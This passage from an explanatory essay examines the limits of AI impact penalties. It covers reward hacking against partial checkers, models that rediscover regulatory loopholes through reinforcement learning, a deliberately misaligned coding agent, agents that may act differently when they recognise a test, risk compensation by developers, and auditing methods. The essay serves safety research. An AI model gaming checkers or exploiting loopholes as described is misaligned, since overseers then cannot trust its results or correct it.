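With p = 0.6 and β = 20, K is at most 0.02, so the share can change by at most 0.1. If 30% of the reference model's answers are wrong but accepted, the trained model's share will be between 20% and 40%. The penalty limits how far the model moves, but not the direction. If the model is already more accurate than the reference, pulling it back toward the reference can make it less accurate.

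Moya and colleagues also prove that no method that uses only the checker's verdicts and other records of training can guarantee fewer accepted wrong answers without losing right ones. Two worlds can share the same checker even though the right answers in one are the accepted wrong answers in the other. The checker gives the same rewards in both worlds, so the same method produces the same model. Anything that makes accepted wrong answers rarer in one world therefore makes right answers rarer in the other.

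The guarantee becomes possible only with more information about which answers are right. In one experiment, the checker looked at only part of each answer. With ordinary training, the model's answers passed the checker 99.4% of the time, but only 2.2% of them were right. When the researchers audited every accepted answer and used the results to correct the training, 97.2% were right. Auditing a quarter of the accepted answers was almost as good, at 95.2%.

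### Heavier penalties in training

Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, trained models in simulated institutions with written rules and a scoring system. For 32 of these institutions, they used real regulations without the amendments that regulators later made to close loopholes. Nobody told the models to look for loopholes, but the main model rediscovered about 61% of them through reinforcement learning.

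The scoring systems deducted points for certain bad outcomes, such as a suspended account. The researchers multiplied these deductions by factors from 0 to 20. With larger deductions, the model took longer to find its first loophole but eventually found about as many. One likely reason is that multiplying the deductions doesn't change the score of a loophole that triggers none.

Limits on the training itself also had little effect. In three of the institutions, the model found 70% of the known loopholes without limits and 57% with the most effective limit, which made its answers less varied. Penalizing the model for moving away from its starting point left the figure between 67% and 73% across a 500-fold range of penalty weights.

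Liu and colleagues also tried closing each loophole as the model found it. In the five institutions where they continued this for 100 rounds, the models kept finding new loopholes throughout. Most of the highest scores came early, though, so many of the later loopholes were less rewarding. The researchers ask readers to interpret these results narrowly, because they simulated the institutions and tried only a few standard defenses.

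Neither paper tested an impact penalty. The divergence penalties measure changes in what a model tends to do, not the effects of its actions on the world. The deductions cover only bad outcomes that someone listed. An impact penalty is meant to cover unlisted changes too, and it might have discouraged some of these loopholes. For example, AUP would penalize a strategy that brings in a great deal of money, because the money makes the agent more able to pursue other goals.

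The argument about the two worlds still partly applies to impact penalties, because raising the penalty's weight can't separate a helpful change from a harmful one with the same measured impact. Most harmful plans that a weak agent considers may have a higher measured impact than the useful ones, but a strong agent may find a harmful plan that doesn't.

### When a safeguard leads to more risk

Even a penalty that works as intended can lead to more disasters if developers respond by taking more risks. Suppose it cuts the chance of disaster per deployment from 10% to 4%. If developers then deploy more than 10/4 = 2.5 times as many agents, the expected number of disasters is higher than it was without the penalty.

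| Penalty | Deployments | Expected disasters | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | 10 | 1.0 | 65% |
| Yes | 10 | 0.4 | 34% |
| Yes | 20 | 0.8 | 56% |
| Yes | 25 | 1.0 | 64% |
| Yes | 40 | 1.6 | 80% |

If the disaster is so bad that it can happen only once, the chance that it happens at all matters more than the expected number of disasters. The break-even point is then slightly higher, at about 2.58 times as many deployments, assuming deployments fail independently.

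A weaker penalty has a lower break-even point. A penalty that cuts the risk per deployment by a fifth becomes a net loss once deployments rise by more than 25%. If it cuts the risk by nine-tenths, deployments can grow tenfold before the benefit is gone. Developers can also cancel the benefit without deploying more agents, by giving them more dangerous work. If the penalty removes 60% of the risk and developers move the agents to tasks that would have a 25% chance of disaster without it, the risk per deployment is back at 10%.

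The danger is greatest when developers overestimate how much the penalty reduces risk. Suppose they believe it has cut each agent's risk of causing a disaster to 1%, and they deploy 100 agents instead of 10. They expect one disaster, as before, but if the true risk is 4%, they should expect four.

These figures count only disasters and leave out the benefits of extra deployments. If people can recover from the disasters, more deployments at a lower risk each may be worthwhile even if they cause more disasters in total. Requiring that the total not rise is therefore a suitable test for severe harm, but not for every kind of mistake.

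### Do people really compensate?

Researchers call this response risk compensation, or the Peltzman effect, after the economist Sam Peltzman, who argued in 1975 that drivers had largely offset improvements in car safety by driving more dangerously. Later evidence from other fields is mixed, and some of it suggests the opposite effect.

*Bicycle helmets and risky behaviour*, a systematic review, summarized 23 articles on whether cyclists who wear helmets take more risks. Eighteen found no support for the idea, three had mixed results, and two supported it, both from the same laboratory. In many of the studies, helmet wearers cycled more safely. *Risk compensation in times of COVID-19* (2024) reviewed whether people keep less distance when they wear face masks and found the evidence inconclusive. It recommended that governments still introduce masks where needed, along with a campaign to prevent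 people from keeping less distance.

An AI company may gain much more from deploying first than a cyclist gains from riding recklessly, so results about helmets may understate how much added safety encourages risk-taking in AI. GovAI's *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App* presents a model in which companies weigh safety against performance, and the systems they deploy can end up just as risky as before, even after a breakthrough that makes many systems easier to align. According to *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance*, this can happen without competition, but competition often makes it worse.

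How much developers compensate depends on how much the risk was holding them back. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants often chose unsafe development even in the version with the highest private risk, because it was faster and paid more. If real developers behave like this, a penalty can't make them much less cautious, so most of the reduction in risk per deployment is a real gain.

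In the opposite case, fear of disaster keeps developers from racing. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a model by Fudenberg and Koh of two firms that face a common risk of disaster. The firms can race indefinitely when the risk is low, but not when it is high. A penalty that made disaster seem less likely could therefore start a race that the firms would otherwise have avoided. These are theoretical models and a stylized experiment, so they show how compensation could arise but not how large it would be.

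Risk compensation is a problem for any safety measure that people trust, including better objectives and human oversight. Developers therefore have a reason to decide how many agents to deploy, and for what, before taking the penalty into account. If the penalty doesn't change those decisions, the full cut from 10% to 4% remains.

### Many agents with a low impact each

A limit on each agent's impact doesn't limit the total. In the earlier example with B = 10, λ = 5 and L = 3, one agent could do at most 6 units of harm. If harms add up, 1,000 such agents could do 6,000. To bring the total back to 6, designers would have to raise λ to 5,000, and each agent would then accept only 0.002 units of impact.

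The combined harm from many agents may also exceed the sum of the harms each would do alone. Suppose 100 factories each have an agent that draws 1% of a river's flow, and the harm is the square of the total percentage drawn, divided by 100. One agent alone does 0.01 units of harm, which adds up to 1 unit across 100 agents, but all of them drawing together do 100 units.

If the impact measure tracks this harm, the measured impact depends heavily on the baseline. A developer who tests one agent alone will measure an impact of 0.01. An agent that accounts for the other 99 will predict that its own share raises the harm from 98.01 to 100, an impact of 1.99. A penalty can therefore respond to crowding, but only if the agent can predict what the others will do.

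Taking other AIs into account can also hide nearly all of an AI's impact. Arbital describes a problem that Stuart Armstrong noticed, in which two AIs have the same task and each will take over if the other stops. Each AI measures its impact by comparing its actions with a world in which it does nothing. Because the other AI would do the work anyway, each measures an impact of nearly 0, even if the task has an impact of 10.

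Comparing the world with one in which neither AI acts would give the right answer of 10. A developer can measure its own agents jointly this way, but it can't easily include its competitors' agents. Someone would have to set a limit on the total and divide it among developers, much as a water authority has to limit the total that factories take from a river.

Some large changes may not look like excessive impact. In the passage about accelerating change that Turner quotes, Christiano adds that people will want AI to help them negotiate, improve institutions and manage new technology, all of which involve large changes. He asks in what sense the terrible outcomes involve "higher objective impact than the intended behaviors". Turner is unsure how limiting any one agent would stop the world from gradually drifting off course.

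A penalty on each agent can still reduce the accumulated side effects of many agents, as long as the number of agents doesn't grow enough to offset the reduction. If every factory's agent drew half as much water, for example, the harm to the river would fall from 100 to 25. This doesn't answer Christiano's concern, which is about changes that people choose to make or feel they have to make.

### Using a penalty without relying on it

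Defenders of impact penalties never offered them as a complete solution, and Turner has described himself as "not that excited about actually using impact measures to restrain advanced AI systems". He values the research mainly because it helps people think clearly about impact and power. Objections to relying on a penalty for a superintelligent agent therefore do not refute most of the defenders' claims.

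The practical case for partial measures concerns agents whose mistakes are still ordinary. Marklund and colleagues argue that capable agents with fixed objectives tend towards catastrophe, but they also note that most known examples of reward hacking are benign and that designers can usually fix the objective afterwards. A penalty that prevents half of these mistakes is useful even if a much stronger agent could get around it.

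*The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) describes a partial penalty that reduced harm by agents based on language models. The agents did favors for one another, some of which could harm a team that wasn't present. Penalizing such side effects reduced the rate of harm in these cases by almost half, from 43.9% to 24.1%. It also reduced the share of favors that the agents granted from 77.5% to 70.5%, so some of the reduction in harm came from helping less.

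There is also some evidence that a penalty can restrain an agent with bad aims. In Overman and Bayati's coding experiment, the agent was deliberately misaligned, and its failures stayed close to the target. But if an agent did harm that nobody noticed, their scheme would count the step as safe and lower the penalty.

For stronger systems, defenders of impact penalties can leave the penalty out of the safety argument, which is the developer's case that a system is safe enough to deploy. Suppose a developer accepts a 5% chance of disaster, and its other safeguards already hold the risk at 5%. Adding a penalty that removes 60% of that risk would lower it to 2%. If the developer claims only that the risk is at most 5%, the claim remains true even if the penalty stops working.

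The developer could instead use the penalty to justify deploying a system whose risk is 12% without it and 4.8% with it, just within the limit. If the penalty then fails, the risk rises to 12%, more than twice what the developer agreed to accept. The penalty gives a false sense of security only when the developer relies on it to meet the limit.

Giving developers no credit for an impact penalty may discourage them from using one, because it can increase training costs or make the agent less useful. Turner's concern about competitive pressure applies especially to safeguards that developers regard as optional.

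Arbital suggests also using an imperfect measure to list a plan's largest predicted effects, so that operators can ask about them before the agent acts. Operators can learn from even an incomplete list, but they can't safely approve the whole plan based on it, because the measure may have missed a large effect.

### Finding where the useful range ends

A developer who relies on a penalty for weaker agents but not for stronger ones has to know the capability level that separates them. Goldilocks' Law doesn't give that level, and the developer can't find it from the agent's own scores either. In the earlier example with one exploit among 10,001 policies, raising the optimization pressure from 1 to 2 made the expected true value fall sharply while the expected proxy reward rose from 0.77 to 2.30. A developer who watched only the proxy would think the agent was improving.

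Measured impact stays low when an agent finds harm that the measure misses, so the developer needs a warning that doesn't depend on the objective or the penalty. One way to get it is to run a test agent in a simulation and give it far more time to plan than the deployed agent will have. If a test agent that searches 100 times as much finds no harmful plan with low measured impact, the developer has some margin before the penalty fails. This works only if the simulation includes the relevant harms and the agent doesn't behave differently because it recognizes the test.

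The developer can also audit real decisions for harm that the measure misses. If 1% of an agent's decisions do such harm, a random sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them. Rarer harms need larger samples, and an audit comes too late for a harm so severe that even one case is too many. The developer would also have to repeat the tests and audits whenever the agent gained new tools or abilities, since these can change which plans are available to it.

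Audits depend on people being able to recognize harm. Moya and colleagues could check their model's answers because each one was either right or wrong. A long plan for a power grid or a company is much harder to judge, and a capable agent may produce plans whose harm no auditor can see. If developers can't tell a harmful plan from a good one, they also can't check whether the penalty is still working.
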